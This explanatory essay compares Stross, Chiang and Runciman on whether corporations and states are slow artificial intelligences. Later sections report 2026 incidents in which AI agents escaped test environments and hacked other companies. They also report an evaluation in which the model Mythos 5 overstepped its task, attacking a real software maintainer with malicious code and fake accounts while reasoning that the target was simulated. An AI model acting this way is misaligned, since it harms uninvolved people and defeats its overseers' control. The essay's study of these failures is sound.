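# Are corporations already artificial intelligences? David Runciman, Charles Stross and Ted Chiang compared

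## What did Charles Stross mean by calling corporations slow AIs?

Several writers have argued that the dangers people expect from artificial intelligence resemble the behaviour of existing institutions, above all corporations and states. Three of them made this argument at almost the same time: Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer with a degree in computer science; Ted Chiang, an American science fiction writer whose "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*; and David Runciman, a British political theorist who taught for many years at Cambridge.

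A few terms recur in their writing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a *paperclip maximiser*, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which, without malice, pursues that goal so thoroughly that it destroys everything else. It would seek money, energy and freedom from interference because these help with nearly any goal. Researchers call such aims *instrumental goals*, as opposed to the final goal they serve. *Alignment* means making a powerful system pursue what the people affected by it actually want. In law, a company is an *artificial person*, which can own property, owe money and appear in court as a human being can.

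Runciman spoke on states, corporations and thinking machines at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in early December 2017. He later developed the idea in a book, *The Handover* (2023), which starts from Thomas Hobbes's account of the state. Chiang's essay, which compares fears of superintelligence with unchecked capitalism, appeared in BuzzFeed News on 18 December. Stross (2017) gave his talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, on 27 December at the Chaos Communication Congress, a gathering of hackers in Leipzig. A reader commenting on the published text asked who had copied whom. Stross replied that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the talk, and that he had been writing about the subject since 2010.

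### A machine made of people

Readers of Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) might have expected his talk to be about the singularity, the moment when self-improving machines change human life beyond prediction. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, that idea is the biggest influence on his career. He has never treated it as good news. In 2026, posting on the forum Hacker News as cstross, he reminded readers that by the end of *Accelerando* "our entire species is extinct".

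In Leipzig he rejected the idea of the singularity altogether. He called transhumanism, the movement that hopes to transcend human limits through technology, "a warmed-over Christian heresy" whose story needs a miracle at several points. He saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming. He said engineers were instead building self-optimising tools, which were no more like human intelligence than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull.

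Stross thought history was a better guide. Among the new developments of the past few centuries, he picked out the arrival of artificial intelligence, by which he meant "the very old, very slow AIs we call corporations". He placed their arrival somewhere between 1553 and 1844. He did not explain the earlier date, which is probably a reference to the English trading venture that became the Muscovy Company. The later date is the year of the Joint Stock Companies Act. Before the Act, founding a company in Britain required a royal charter or an act of Parliament. Afterwards, anyone could register one for a fee, and it would exist as a legal person separate from its owners.

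Stross took his definition of a corporation from Stewart Kyd, who wrote the first English treatise on corporate law in 1793–94. Kyd defines a corporation as a collection of individuals united into one body, with "perpetual succession under an artificial form" and a legal capacity to act, in several respects, as an individual. It can hold property, take on obligations, sue and be sued. Any further powers depend on "the design of its institution". On stage, Stross read out a shortened version and asked whether it sounded like a piece of software. It may well have to a room full of programmers, since Kyd describes a set of rules that keeps running while the people who carry it out come and go.

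In Stross's picture, those people are like the cells of a body. A company keeps each of them only as long as they can do their assigned task, and can replace them with another person or, increasingly, a program, much as a surgeon replaces a group of cells with a prosthesis. Chief executives are replaceable too. They can train the company to serve their personal desires only up to a point, and Stross gave the example of Harvey Weinstein, whose film company had dismissed him that autumn. The word "slow" also fits, because a system with human parts cannot decide faster than people can read, meet and sign.

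He added that corporations have a life cycle. A typical firm on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts under 20 today, which he attributed largely to corporations buying one another. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because counts of this kind normally measure how long a firm stays in the index, and a firm can drop out because its share price lagged without going out of business. Short lifespans also conflict with his description of corporations as "very old", which fits the corporate form but not most corporations. A population of short-lived firms that buy each other looks quite unlike the single, lasting superintelligence of Bostrom's story.

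Stross (2019) gave his clearest account of how literally he meant this two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence: Threat or Menace?*, at the University of Edinburgh's *IT Futures* conference. His example was Boeing. A 787 airliner has around six million parts, and no engineer could come close to designing one alone, but Boeing developed a way to design, test, build and maintain it that does not rely on any one person. Stross called this the Boeing "Chinese Room", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Stross did not think Boeing had a mind "as such", but he said it "functions as an ad-hoc rules-based AI system" and has drives like those of a living thing: it grows, feeds on revenue and invades new niches.

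So the claim is about what a corporation does, and doesn't require it to think or feel. That makes it much easier to defend than the slogan suggests, but it also means the claim applies to many other organizations. An army, a church or a tax office can do things that no single member could, by procedures that outlast them all, and Stross gives no reason to treat companies as a special case. Instead, he describes the goals that companies pursue.

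### What a company is after

Stross thought Elon Musk was afraid of the wrong machine. Musk had warned the public about software that behaves like a paperclip maximiser, but Stross described Musk's own companies as maximisers too: Tesla of batteries, SpaceX of orbital payloads and SolarCity of solar panels. He argued that all three had an architecture designed to maximise the return to shareholders, even if in doing so they "cook the planet the shareholders have to live on".

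Stross's joke rests on a theory that firms have goals at two levels. Each firm has an overt goal, such as making electric cars, brewing beer or selling life insurance. It also needs revenue, because a firm that makes no money goes bust or is taken over by a larger one. It usually earns that revenue by pursuing its overt goal, but occasionally it takes a shortcut and tries to change its surroundings so that money comes in regardless of what it makes.

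On stage, Stross called revenue a "common implicit Paperclip Maximizer goal". In the published text, Stross kept that phrase and added terms from AI safety, writing that firms are "subject to instrumental convergence" (the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means) and that making money is "an instrumental goal".

Revenue can hardly be both a company's final goal and a means to that goal. Bostrom's machine pursues paperclips for their own sake and would seek money only to get more of them. If a brewery seeks revenue only as a means, then beer is its final goal, yet no brewery shows signs of making beer without limit. If revenue is the final goal, then beer is only a means, and the brewery will drop it for anything that pays better. Some companies do behave like that, changing their products entirely while keeping their shareholders. But treating revenue as a means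 describes ordinary firms better, and it supports the milder conclusion that a company can be expected to seek money and favorable laws whatever else it sets out to do.

Stross also uses revenue, profit and shareholder return interchangeably, although they can diverge. In his own example, Uber gave up profit for growth by subsidising its drivers to put competitors out of business.

Stross then conceded that, unlike the "naive vision" of the paperclip maximiser, existing AIs have "multiple agendas": the overt goal, profit, expansion into new areas, and the desires of whoever is in charge. A week later, O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) left out this concession and summarised the talk as saying that corporations are "the runaway artificial entity with a single goal".

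A system with four goals could still be a paperclip maximiser. It can combine the goals into one score and maximise that, and if clean air counts for nothing in the score, having four goals doesn't make the people who breathe it any safer. Bostrom's machine is deadly because it never has enough and nobody can change its goal or stop it, not because it has only one goal. Stross also defines his maximiser as able to improve itself but with "no ability to vary its goal".

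A company fails that test. Its board can change the business, its owners can sell it, and a court can break it up. The person in charge may also want something the shareholders don't, as when a chief executive spends shareholders' money on a jet. The company's apparent set of weighted goals is a bargain among people, who renegotiate it all the time. "Paperclip maximiser" is therefore a loose label for a single firm, which has a strong tendency to pursue money but can be partly steered by people.

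### Cars, and how regulation fails

Stross may have felt the difficulty himself, because his longest example extends beyond any single firm. He granted that the car industry "in isolation" is not a pure paperclip maximiser. But mass motoring needs filling stations and pipelines, which in turn need access to the land above the oil, and he links this need to an occupying army in Iraq and a client dictatorship in Saudi Arabia. At home, cars bring jaywalking laws and sprawling suburbs, and sprawl is bad for buses and trams, which work best in dense cities. Companies hire lobbyists to get laws that suit them, and pay bribes when they can get away with it. Ernest Marples, the minister who oversaw the cuts to Britain's railways in the 1960s, made a considerable fortune from shares in a motorway construction company.

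Stross sees the outline of "a paperclip maximizing ecosystem" in the carmakers together with the oil companies, road builders and accident insurers. By the World Health Organization's figures, this ecosystem kills about 1.25 million people a year on the roads as a side effect of selling cars. Stross compared this to a permanent First World War, though the actual war killed soldiers at roughly twice that yearly rate.

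The example is strong because nobody chose that death toll. But an ecosystem, unlike a corporation, has no board or bank account, and its members want different things. Accident insurers, for instance, pay when cars crash, so they benefit from safer cars. Stross is describing something closer to what economists call an externality, meaning harm to people outside the bargain, than to an agent pursuing a goal. That may be worse, since there is nobody to negotiate with.

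The car is also his best evidence that people can control such systems. In the 1930s, indicators and brakes on all four wheels were optional extras, and a driver's best hope in a 50 km/h crash was to be thrown clear and land on something soft. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and cars of the 1970s had no crumple zones. Governments made manufacturers add these features, and cars remained fast and comfortable. One could call this half a century of alignment work, done from the outside on a system that was already running.

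Stross named two ways this kind of control breaks down. In *regulatory capture*, an industry gains control of the body meant to police it. His example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telecoms company Verizon who headed the American communications regulator. Pai had just voted to scrap the rules on net neutrality, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. Capture can happen without bribery, because a government that wants to regulate a complex technology has to hire people who understand it, and most of them come from the industry. Once in office, they may end up helping former colleagues by raising barriers against new competitors or dismantling protections for the public.

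*Regulatory lag* is the other failure, in which the technology changes before the rule takes effect. Stross said the European Union's requirement that websites warn visitors about cookies would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it came in 2011, when trackers already had methods that did not use cookies. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, said in 1995 that the web went through five years of change every twelve months. At that rate, the rule was nearly a century late. In the month of the talk, the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service. The company had begun eight years earlier, and Stross said a taxi driver "can get awfully hungry" in that time.

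Regulatory capture doesn't depend on the comparison with AI, and economists had described it decades earlier. The word "slow" does matter for regulatory lag. Legislators and carmakers both move only as fast as their meetings allow, so the law can eventually catch up with a carmaker. Stross expected the law to do much worse against "true AIs that evolve too fast" for it.

Stross's largest political claim has the least evidence behind it. He said the upheavals of the time were best understood as "the capture of post-1917 democratic institutions by large-scale AIs", and he read the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election largely as protests against an establishment that put corporations ahead of voters. His evidence was the lobbying he had already described and his own impression of the public mood. He did not show that voters in 2016 were angry about corporate power in particular, or weigh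 other explanations, such as immigration and the financial crisis.

Stross told the audience, "I don't have an answer to how we regulate new technologies." In print he called the piece polemical and said he wanted to start a discussion.

### How the forecast has aged

Stross expected that software would soon serve the old slow AIs: propaganda aimed at individual voters, faked video, apps tuned to addict their users, and an app that could direct a mob to its victims. He correctly predicted that almost anyone would be able to make convincing fake video in less than a decade, but he was too sceptical about self-directed AI.

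Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that by 2025 AI agents were automating programming tasks that take a person hours. On their account, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and in July were hacking other companies. Swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. The three were marking the anniversary of a book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone, and their account reflects that view, with talk of AI "civilizations". The main facts do not depend on their account alone, since Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also describes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google escaping their test environments and hacking into other companies' systems.

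If "self-directed" means choosing one's own steps towards a goal, including steps nobody asked for, such AI arrived within nine years of the talk. It is harder to say whether these systems have purposes of their own. Writers close to Stross say they don't, including the novelist and critic Cory Doctorow, who shares the slow AI view. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake*, Doctorow (2026) wrote, "No, it didn't 'go rogue.'" He thinks the people inside AI companies have badly frightened themselves.

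Stross has taken the same side. In September 2025 he wrote on his blog, *Charlie's Diary*, that the technology behind the boom in AI data centres is "not AI (it is, at best, deep learning)", and in December that large language models (LLMs) "are not intelligent". In August 2026 he wrote in *On the non-use of AI in my writing process* (Stross 2026) that he saw "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience". He argued that they associate words but have no body and no way to connect the words with things in the world. In his view, people sense a mind behind the text for the same reason their ancestors saw droppings by the waterhole and thought of lions.

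Stross may be right that language models are not sentient. But in Edinburgh he treated Boeing as a working AI system because of what it could do, even though it has no mind either. A language model agent that writes software for hours or breaks into a company's network passes the same test, so he cannot consistently exclude it for lacking a mind.

His warning about speed has held up better. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that about two months passed between the first agents reaching the internet and OpenAI's partial admission at the end of July, and that outsiders learned only in August how much worse the incident had been than OpenAI had admitted. The cookie rule came fifteen years late, but in this case the hacking was over before any legislator could have known there was something to regulate.

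Stross's attention has moved from the corporation to the people who run it. In the December 2025 post, he tried to explain why executives were forcing language models on their staff even though, in a study he cited, tools from early 2025 had made programmers 19% slower. Stross reasoned that chief executives spend much of the day judging between rival arguments, and that language models are very good at producing plausible arguments, so they fool the people who sign the large contracts. If he is right, the bias of a few executives can misdirect a whole company, which makes the company a poor maximiser.

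The shift had begun earlier. In a Stuttgart talk in November 2023, *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus*, Stross (2023) said he was worried about an ideology common among Silicon Valley billionaires, a bundle of beliefs that includes transhumanism and longtermism. He traced it to an uncritical reading of bad old science fiction. These men, in a line that Willison (2023) picked out, "mistook a dystopia for a road map". The talk's subject was the desires of the people in charge, which Stross had put last on his list of a corporation's agendas in Leipzig in 2017. The individual billionaire had hardly mattered in that earlier talk. Stross told the audience he was picking on Musk only because Musk was the loudest at the moment, and that it would have been Steve Jobs in 2007 and Bill Gates in 1997.

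## Does Ted Chiang say that corporations are AIs?

Ted Chiang comes close to saying so only once. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), his essay for BuzzFeed News, he wrote that "we are already surrounded by machines that demonstrate a complete lack of insight", and that we call them corporations. In the next sentence he took part of this back, because corporations "don't operate autonomously". He made the comparison in the opposite direction from Stross, likening the AI that Silicon Valley feared to a corporation. His main subject was the people who run technology companies, whom Stross also turned to some years later.

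### The strawberry picker

Chiang began with Elon Musk, who had told American state governors that summer that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation. In an interview with Vanity Fair, Musk gave the example of a strawberry-picking AI that redesigns itself to pick more strawberries, and eventually decides that the best way is to cover the whole surface of the Earth with strawberry fields. The story is a version of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. Chiang thought it would sound absurd to most people, and asked why so many technologists took it seriously.

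Chiang argued that people in Silicon Valley imagined superintelligence this way because they already knew start-ups, which hope to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and end up with a monopoly. He thought the idea of superintelligence was so vague that they could just as well have imagined a genie that solves all the world's problems, or a mathematician that spends its time on theorems too abstract for people to follow. Instead, they imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism".

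People who predict an AI catastrophe assume that nobody will be able to stop the machine. Chiang saw a parallel in internet companies, which had grown up with almost no regulation, among people who took it as an axiom that governments had no authority online. Uber, for example, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

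Chiang then borrowed the psychological term *insight*, which means a patient's recognition that they are ill or, more broadly, the ability to notice patterns in one's own behaviour. He had once found it odd that an AI could solve problems no human could, yet never step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Corporations made this seem less odd to him. Their executives can presumably step back, but under capitalism they gain nothing by doing so, and they learn to replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides". Chiang concluded that the AI that technologists fear, "a devil in their own image", is unchecked capitalism in disguise.

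Chiang's account of the corporation differs from Stross's, in which people are like replaceable cells. Chiang describes people who are perfectly capable of using their judgment but have strong reasons not to.

Chiang's argument has a gap where it moves from people to machines. He wrote that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest, including its own. But judging whether a plan is good requires a standard of what is good, so insight helps a person or a machine only if they also care about the right things. An AI whose only standard is the number of strawberries could examine its own behaviour very carefully and still find nothing wrong.

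Chiang wanted companies to have the kind of wake-up call that makes people rethink their priorities. He said they need not abandon capitalism, only rethink how they practise it. This is a surprisingly mild remedy, because if the market doesn't reward executives for using their judgement, asking them to use it will achieve little. Chiang pointed out that people who get carried away often need a friend, a relative or a therapist to tell them so. A company's nearest equivalents are regulators, courts and journalists, and the carmakers in Stross's example fitted seat belts because governments made them.

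### Alexander's reply

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander partly agreed with the comparison in his 2018 reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability, and Alexander expected a future superintelligence to belong to the same family of non-human optimisers. He also expected it to share one of their faults, knowing what people value without caring about it. The people who make up Facebook know that users enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

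He objected to the conclusion Chiang drew from the likeness. Suppose someone notices that fusion power plants would resemble stars, says that stars are the real fusion plants, and concludes that nobody will ever build one on Earth. The two do work by the same mechanism, but that doesn't support the conclusion. If anything, stars show that fusion works. In the same way, a company that ruthlessly pursues money is some evidence that a powerful system with a bad goal can do great damage.

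Alexander also objected that Chiang had accused an entire region of California of *projection*, or attributing one's own faults to somebody else. In his own practice, Alexander was very reluctant to assume this of patients he did not know well. He described amateur therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must unconsciously hate them herself, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. To show how easy it is to invent such explanations, he made one up for physics, in which superstar scientists like Einstein help science departments suck up money that should go to the arts, and so Einstein naturally imagines stars that suck in everything around them. Since anyone can do this to any theory, it doesn't help separate true theories from false ones.

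Alexander also thought Chiang had the history wrong. The worry about AI came from Bostrom, who was at Oxford, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before Silicon Valley's tycoons did. Alexander compared Chiang to someone who dismisses global warming because Hollywood celebrities talk about it and Hollywood has scandals.

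The historical point is the strongest objection to Chiang's argument. Chiang was explaining why people hold a belief, and such an explanation can give us reason to doubt the belief if it shows that people would have held it whether or not it was true. But the explanation has to fit the people who hold the belief, and a theory about the habits of start-up founders does not fit an Oxford philosopher. Even if the founders are projecting, that is little reassurance, because, as a reader commenting as yodelyak pointed out, the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI are those that put money first. If Chiang is right about those companies, their founders' fears may accurately describe what they will build.

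Alexander gave little direct argument that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, and told a commenter, Sniffnoy, that he would answer Chiang's object-level argument when Chiang made one. Sniffnoy replied that Chiang already had, by claiming that a superintelligence might take almost any form. Chiang presents his mathematician as one of the harmless forms. A reader called MrBubu replied that if he cared only about theorems and had the power, he would turn the atoms of your body into part of his brain to prove better ones. This is the standard argument about instrumental goals, which Chiang does not answer in his essay.

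The best defence of Chiang also came from the comments. A reader called komponisto wrote that the essay is about capitalism, which Chiang argues is dangerous for the reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. On that reading, Chiang doesn't need to claim that AI is safe, and Alexander's fusion example doesn't refute his argument.

This is a fair account of most of the essay. Chiang could delete every remark about superintelligence and his complaints about Uber and Facebook would stand. But he also wrote that the doomsayers' fears were probably genuine, and added, "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". Read strictly, this means only that sincerity doesn't prove the threat is real, which is true. But Chiang went straight on to say that the fears reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. Earlier he had written, "We don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind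 research division".

The comparison with capitalism cannot support that claim about AI. Chiang's one separate reason was that AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that had mastered the board game Go in days, relied on techniques that were no use in the physical world. Robots were still a long way from scrambling eggs in a stranger's kitchen. But the AI agents that hacked into other companies in 2026 did not need physical skills to do it.

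Most of Alexander's criticism does not apply to Stross, who used the history of corporations to predict how computer-based AI would develop. As a commenter called oneMerlin noted, Stross did not use the comparison to call fears of AI absurd or to accuse anyone of projection.

### From machine to tool

In his later statements, Chiang treats corporations as the owners of AI rather than as AIs themselves. He said on *The Ezra Klein Show* in 2021 that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world ran like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income, because they are afraid that companies will use it to cut jobs and raise profits. In such a world, he said, people could weigh the technology's merits and drawbacks without having to worry about what corporations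 would do with it.

This argument is stronger than the one in the 2017 essay because it concerns harms, such as unemployment, that an owner's motives can explain. But it hardly applies to an AI that nobody can control, which might be as dangerous in Copenhagen as in San Francisco. Chiang addressed that fear separately in the New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* (2021). He discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which programs design better and better versions of themselves without end, and argued that it looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. Alexander had asked for this kind of argument, about the machines rather than the people who fear them.

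Two years later, also in The New Yorker, Chiang asked *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* and suggested thinking of AI as a management consultancy. Executives sometimes hire consultants to recommend job cuts they already want to make, so that they can say the idea came from experts, and software could give them the same cover. Pennington (2023), summarising the essay, found the comparison comforting because it would mean people can control what AI does to society, and alarming because that control would depend on the heads of very powerful companies putting something ahead of profit. Chiang's wake-up call has the same difficulty.

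Chiang has kept to this view. In *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, Erickson (2025) asked him about free will in a world full of surveillance. Chiang replied that big corporations use people's data to influence what they buy and what they think about politics, but that "it is also within our power to resist". He said that people who are aware of these forces can reduce the effect on themselves, though not easily. He was relying on customers to have the insight he had asked companies for eight years earlier.

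In October 2026 Chiang talked to the novelist Charlie Jane Anders (2026) for *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. "It is very easy to see how A.I. helps capital against labor," he said, and very hard to see how it helps labour against capital. He found it useful to follow the writer Ali Alkhatib in thinking of AI as an ideological project that moves authority from individuals to centralised power. AI in this sense is even less like a corporation than the strawberry picker was, because it is something corporations use on other people.

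*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) uses Chiang's remark to Klein as an example of how easily people conflate the two kinds of problem. The capitalism problems include who pays for AI's energy and whether AI companies take publishers' content and revenue. The technological problems include models that flatter their users or sound confident without evidence. The two kinds overlap, because developers choose to train models that please people, and companies have commercial reasons for that choice.

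### A machine that knew better

An incident in July 2026 bears on Chiang's idea of insight. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

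In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident in simulation. They took the model's own summary of its work from just before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they stopped to ask it about the maintainer. With about four added facts, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With sixteen, it still attacked in all 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would cause real harm.

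Part of this fits Chiang's essay well. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people, so in many runs the model never stopped to question what it was doing. Chiang had found that behaviour odd in fictional AIs. But Mythos 5 judged the plan correctly when asked, which makes it more like the executives in his essay than the strawberry-picking AI.

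When the model did consider who its target was, it often settled on the convenient answer that the maintainer was simulated. It argued, for example, that no responsible designer would set an exercise that harmed a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued fifteen kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they call this motivated reasoning. Such reasoning makes it less useful to step back and ask whether a plan is a good idea.

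A direct prohibition worked better than knowledge. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three runs out of 25, which is alarming but far fewer than the previous 25 out of 25. This suggests that the oversight Chiang found missing from the internet matters more than the insight he hoped companies would develop. The institute has since worked on the security of its tests, and says they must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

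The experiment shows that good answers don't guarantee good conduct, but it doesn't show that insight is useless. The gap between words and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was slight or absent in several models. A model that answers a direct question well may also not be applying that judgement in the middle of a long task.

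The researchers tentatively suggest that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the job. They call their evidence indirect because they had no detailed information about the training. If they are right, Mythos 5 resembles a corporation as Chiang's qualification describes it, in that the judgement was available but the system of rewards did not encourage its use.

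Chiang's Denmark question is harder to apply here. A government institute ran the test and nobody stood to profit from the attack, so free health care and a basic income would not have protected the maintainer. Capitalism may have influenced a company's earlier decision about what to train the model for, because customers pay for agents that complete their tasks.

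## Why does Runciman start from Hobbes and the state?

Runciman starts from Hobbes because Hobbes explained in 1651 how people could build something far more powerful than themselves but no cleverer. Stross and Chiang wrote mainly about companies, but Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, puts the state first, partly because it is older. He dates the modern state to the seventeenth century, the modern corporation to the eighteenth and nineteenth, and AI to the twentieth. He argues that building thinking machines required the power of states and corporations.

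Runciman's first chapter begins with an exercise from management training. A team must cross a conference-room carpet, which stands for a river full of sharks, by stepping only on a few sheets of paper. Nobody can cross alone, so the members have to act as a bridge for one another and agree on a plan. Runciman notes that a group can do one of these things without the other. The slaves who built the pyramids supplied their strength but had no say in the plan, while a team of architects can make every decision and leave the lifting to others. Machines vary in the same way. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing. Runciman therefore treats whether a state can think and whether it can act as separate questions.

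### Robot, algorithm or AI

Hobbes begins *Leviathan* by comparing bodies to clockwork. If life is only a movement of limbs that starts from somewhere inside, he asks, why not say that a watch has an artificial life? The heart is a spring, the nerves are strings and the joints are wheels. People can go further and imitate a human being by making the state, "an Artificiall Man; though of greater stature and strength than the Naturall", which they create for their own protection. The picture at the front of the book shows a giant whose body is made up of small people.

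Runciman tries out modern words for Hobbes's Leviathan. He rejects "robot" because a robot is physical, and nobody has ever seen or touched a Leviathan. "Algorithm" fits better, since no one can touch an algorithm either. A recipe is an algorithm that produces food, and on this reading the state is a procedure that produces safer, healthier and happier people. The historian of science George Dyson went further in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), reading Hobbes's state as a diffuse artificial organism that combines the thoughts of its members, much like a neural network.

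Runciman likes Dyson's idea but concludes that it doesn't fit. Hobbes never describes the state as a thinking machine, and he doesn't think a watch can think either. The state's parts move together, which makes it strong, but "the state is no smarter than the rest of us". Hobbes believed that groups tended to be stupider than their members. He was writing during the English Civil War, just after the Thirty Years War had devastated much of Europe, and he thought an endless violent quarrel over who should rule was worse than the risk of an idiot king. He therefore preferred monarchy and wanted a machine that even a fool could operate.

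Runciman goes too far when he writes that Hobbes nowhere gives the state an intelligence of its own. Hobbes's introduction gives the artificial man a memory, in the form of counsellors, and "an artificial reason and will", in the form of equity and laws. In chapter 26 he adds that this artificial man's reason, not the wisdom of judges, makes the law. But the reasoning comes from the sovereign, who is a human being or an assembly of them, and Hobbes doesn't suggest that the state can work out anything its members could not. That is enough for Runciman's argument, which only requires that the state's advantage lies in something other than intelligence.

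Runciman settles on the term *artificial agent*, meaning something people have made that can act in the world in its own right. He says the state has *superagency*, the power to act on a superhuman scale, rather than superior intelligence. A king, for example, can send armies to war even if he is no wiser than his cook.

### The mask

To explain how one man's action can be an act of the state, Runciman goes back to the Latin word *persona*, a mask. An actor speaks from behind the mask, and the audience takes the words as the character's. Hobbes builds a theory of politics on this in chapter 16. For Hobbes, a person is someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of someone or something he represents. Whoever owns the words is their *author*, and the representative is an *actor* who speaks with the author's authority. For example, when an agent signs a contract for a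 client, the client has to pay.

Hobbes then supposes that everyone in a crowd agrees with everyone else to give the same ruler this authority. From that moment, in his view, each of them is an author of whatever the ruler does, even if the ruler declares a war they hate. The crowd becomes one person because it has a single representative, and its members need not agree about anything else.

Scholars disagree about what sort of person this makes the state. Hobbes allows that a rector can represent a church, or an overseer a bridge, although a bridge can neither act nor appoint anyone. In such cases people attribute the representative's actions to the thing represented "by fiction". In his 1999 lecture *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, the historian Quentin Skinner called the state a purely artificial person. Runciman replied that it was better to call it a person by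 fiction, and Skinner later agreed. Simendić (2018), in *Persona Civitatis and Thomas Hobbes's Definition of a Commonwealth*, disagrees with both, because Hobbes compares the state to a man, or even a God, made by humans, but never to an artificial person. He adds that the state also includes the multitude of actual people.

In *The Handover*, Runciman writes that Hobbes called the state an "artificial person". If Simendić is right about the wording, this is a slight misquotation, but the argument depends on people treating the ruler's acts as the state's, not on the phrase. Treating them this way has real effects. For example, a government still owes money after the ministers who borrowed it are gone. A person by fiction also needs no mind, which fits Runciman's claim that the state can act without thinking.

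Runciman is less careful when he talks. In a public discussion of the book with Lewis in November 2023 (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*), he said that the first line of *Leviathan* "says the state is a robot" and that democracy is an algorithm. Publicity for the American edition included the line "states and corporations are robots, too" (Bear Pond Books, *The Handover*). Cambridge Literary Festival's *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs* (2023) advertised them as entities that "need never die", although Runciman writes in his introduction that all of them must die eventually. He had already talked about the idea on a podcast hosted by Azhar (2020), titled *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*.

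Smith's favourable review in Literary Review, *Cyborgs Old & New*, credits Runciman with the view that the state and the corporation are two "artificial intelligences", and adds that Hobbes explicitly thought of the state in such terms. Runciman concludes the opposite in his first chapter. The difference determines whether people have to worry about being outwitted by a superior intelligence or about what an ordinary fool might do with a superagent.

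### Worms in the entrails

Runciman accepts that ancient Rome and the Catholic Church were also superhuman agents, but he thinks modern states and corporations differ chiefly in that people can copy them. Earlier societies found it very hard to move a way of organising life from one place to another, whereas modern ones work more or less regardless of who runs them and where. His example is Denmark and South Korea, which "must have something in common" to be so prosperous when they share so little else.

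In *The Handover by David Runciman* (Open Letters Review), Steve Donoghue calls this passage "startlingly stupid". The inference is weak, because it leaves out the countries that copied the same constitutions and company laws and stayed poor. In *David Runciman's armchair politics* (New Statesman), Eagleton (2023) adds that feudalism also spread over vast areas, and that nobody can understand how the British and Bolivian states came about without studying colonialism, conflict and revolution. Runciman's claim is much stronger for companies than for states, which have more often spread by conquest. Once British law let anyone register a company for a fee, making another one was a matter of paperwork.

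Hobbes feared corporations as rival powers inside the state, whether or not they made a profit. In chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, on the things that weaken a state, he calls them lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man". The corporations of his day included chartered towns as well as trading companies, and just before this line he complains of towns rich enough to raise an army. Bryan Appleyard, who quotes the line in Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), takes it as a warning about companies like Google and Meta, but the East India Company, which later had its own army, is closer to what Hobbes had in mind. Runciman told Lewis that even the most powerful companies today lack an army and a currency, and that the US Treasury stopped Mark Zuckerberg's planned currency, Libra.

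Runciman wants both kinds of machine, states and corporations, but fears them for different reasons. In *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, his review for The New Yorker, Lewis-Kraus (2023) quotes Runciman connecting them with two fears about AI. The first, which Runciman connects with states, is that people will build machines they can't switch off, because they depend on them too much or can't find the switch. The second, which he connects with corporations, is that machines will copy themselves until they swamp their makers. An unrestrained state becomes exploitative and corrupt, while companies with too much freedom let the people making the money also make the rules. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the space between these dangers a "narrow corridor", in which state and society keep each other in check.

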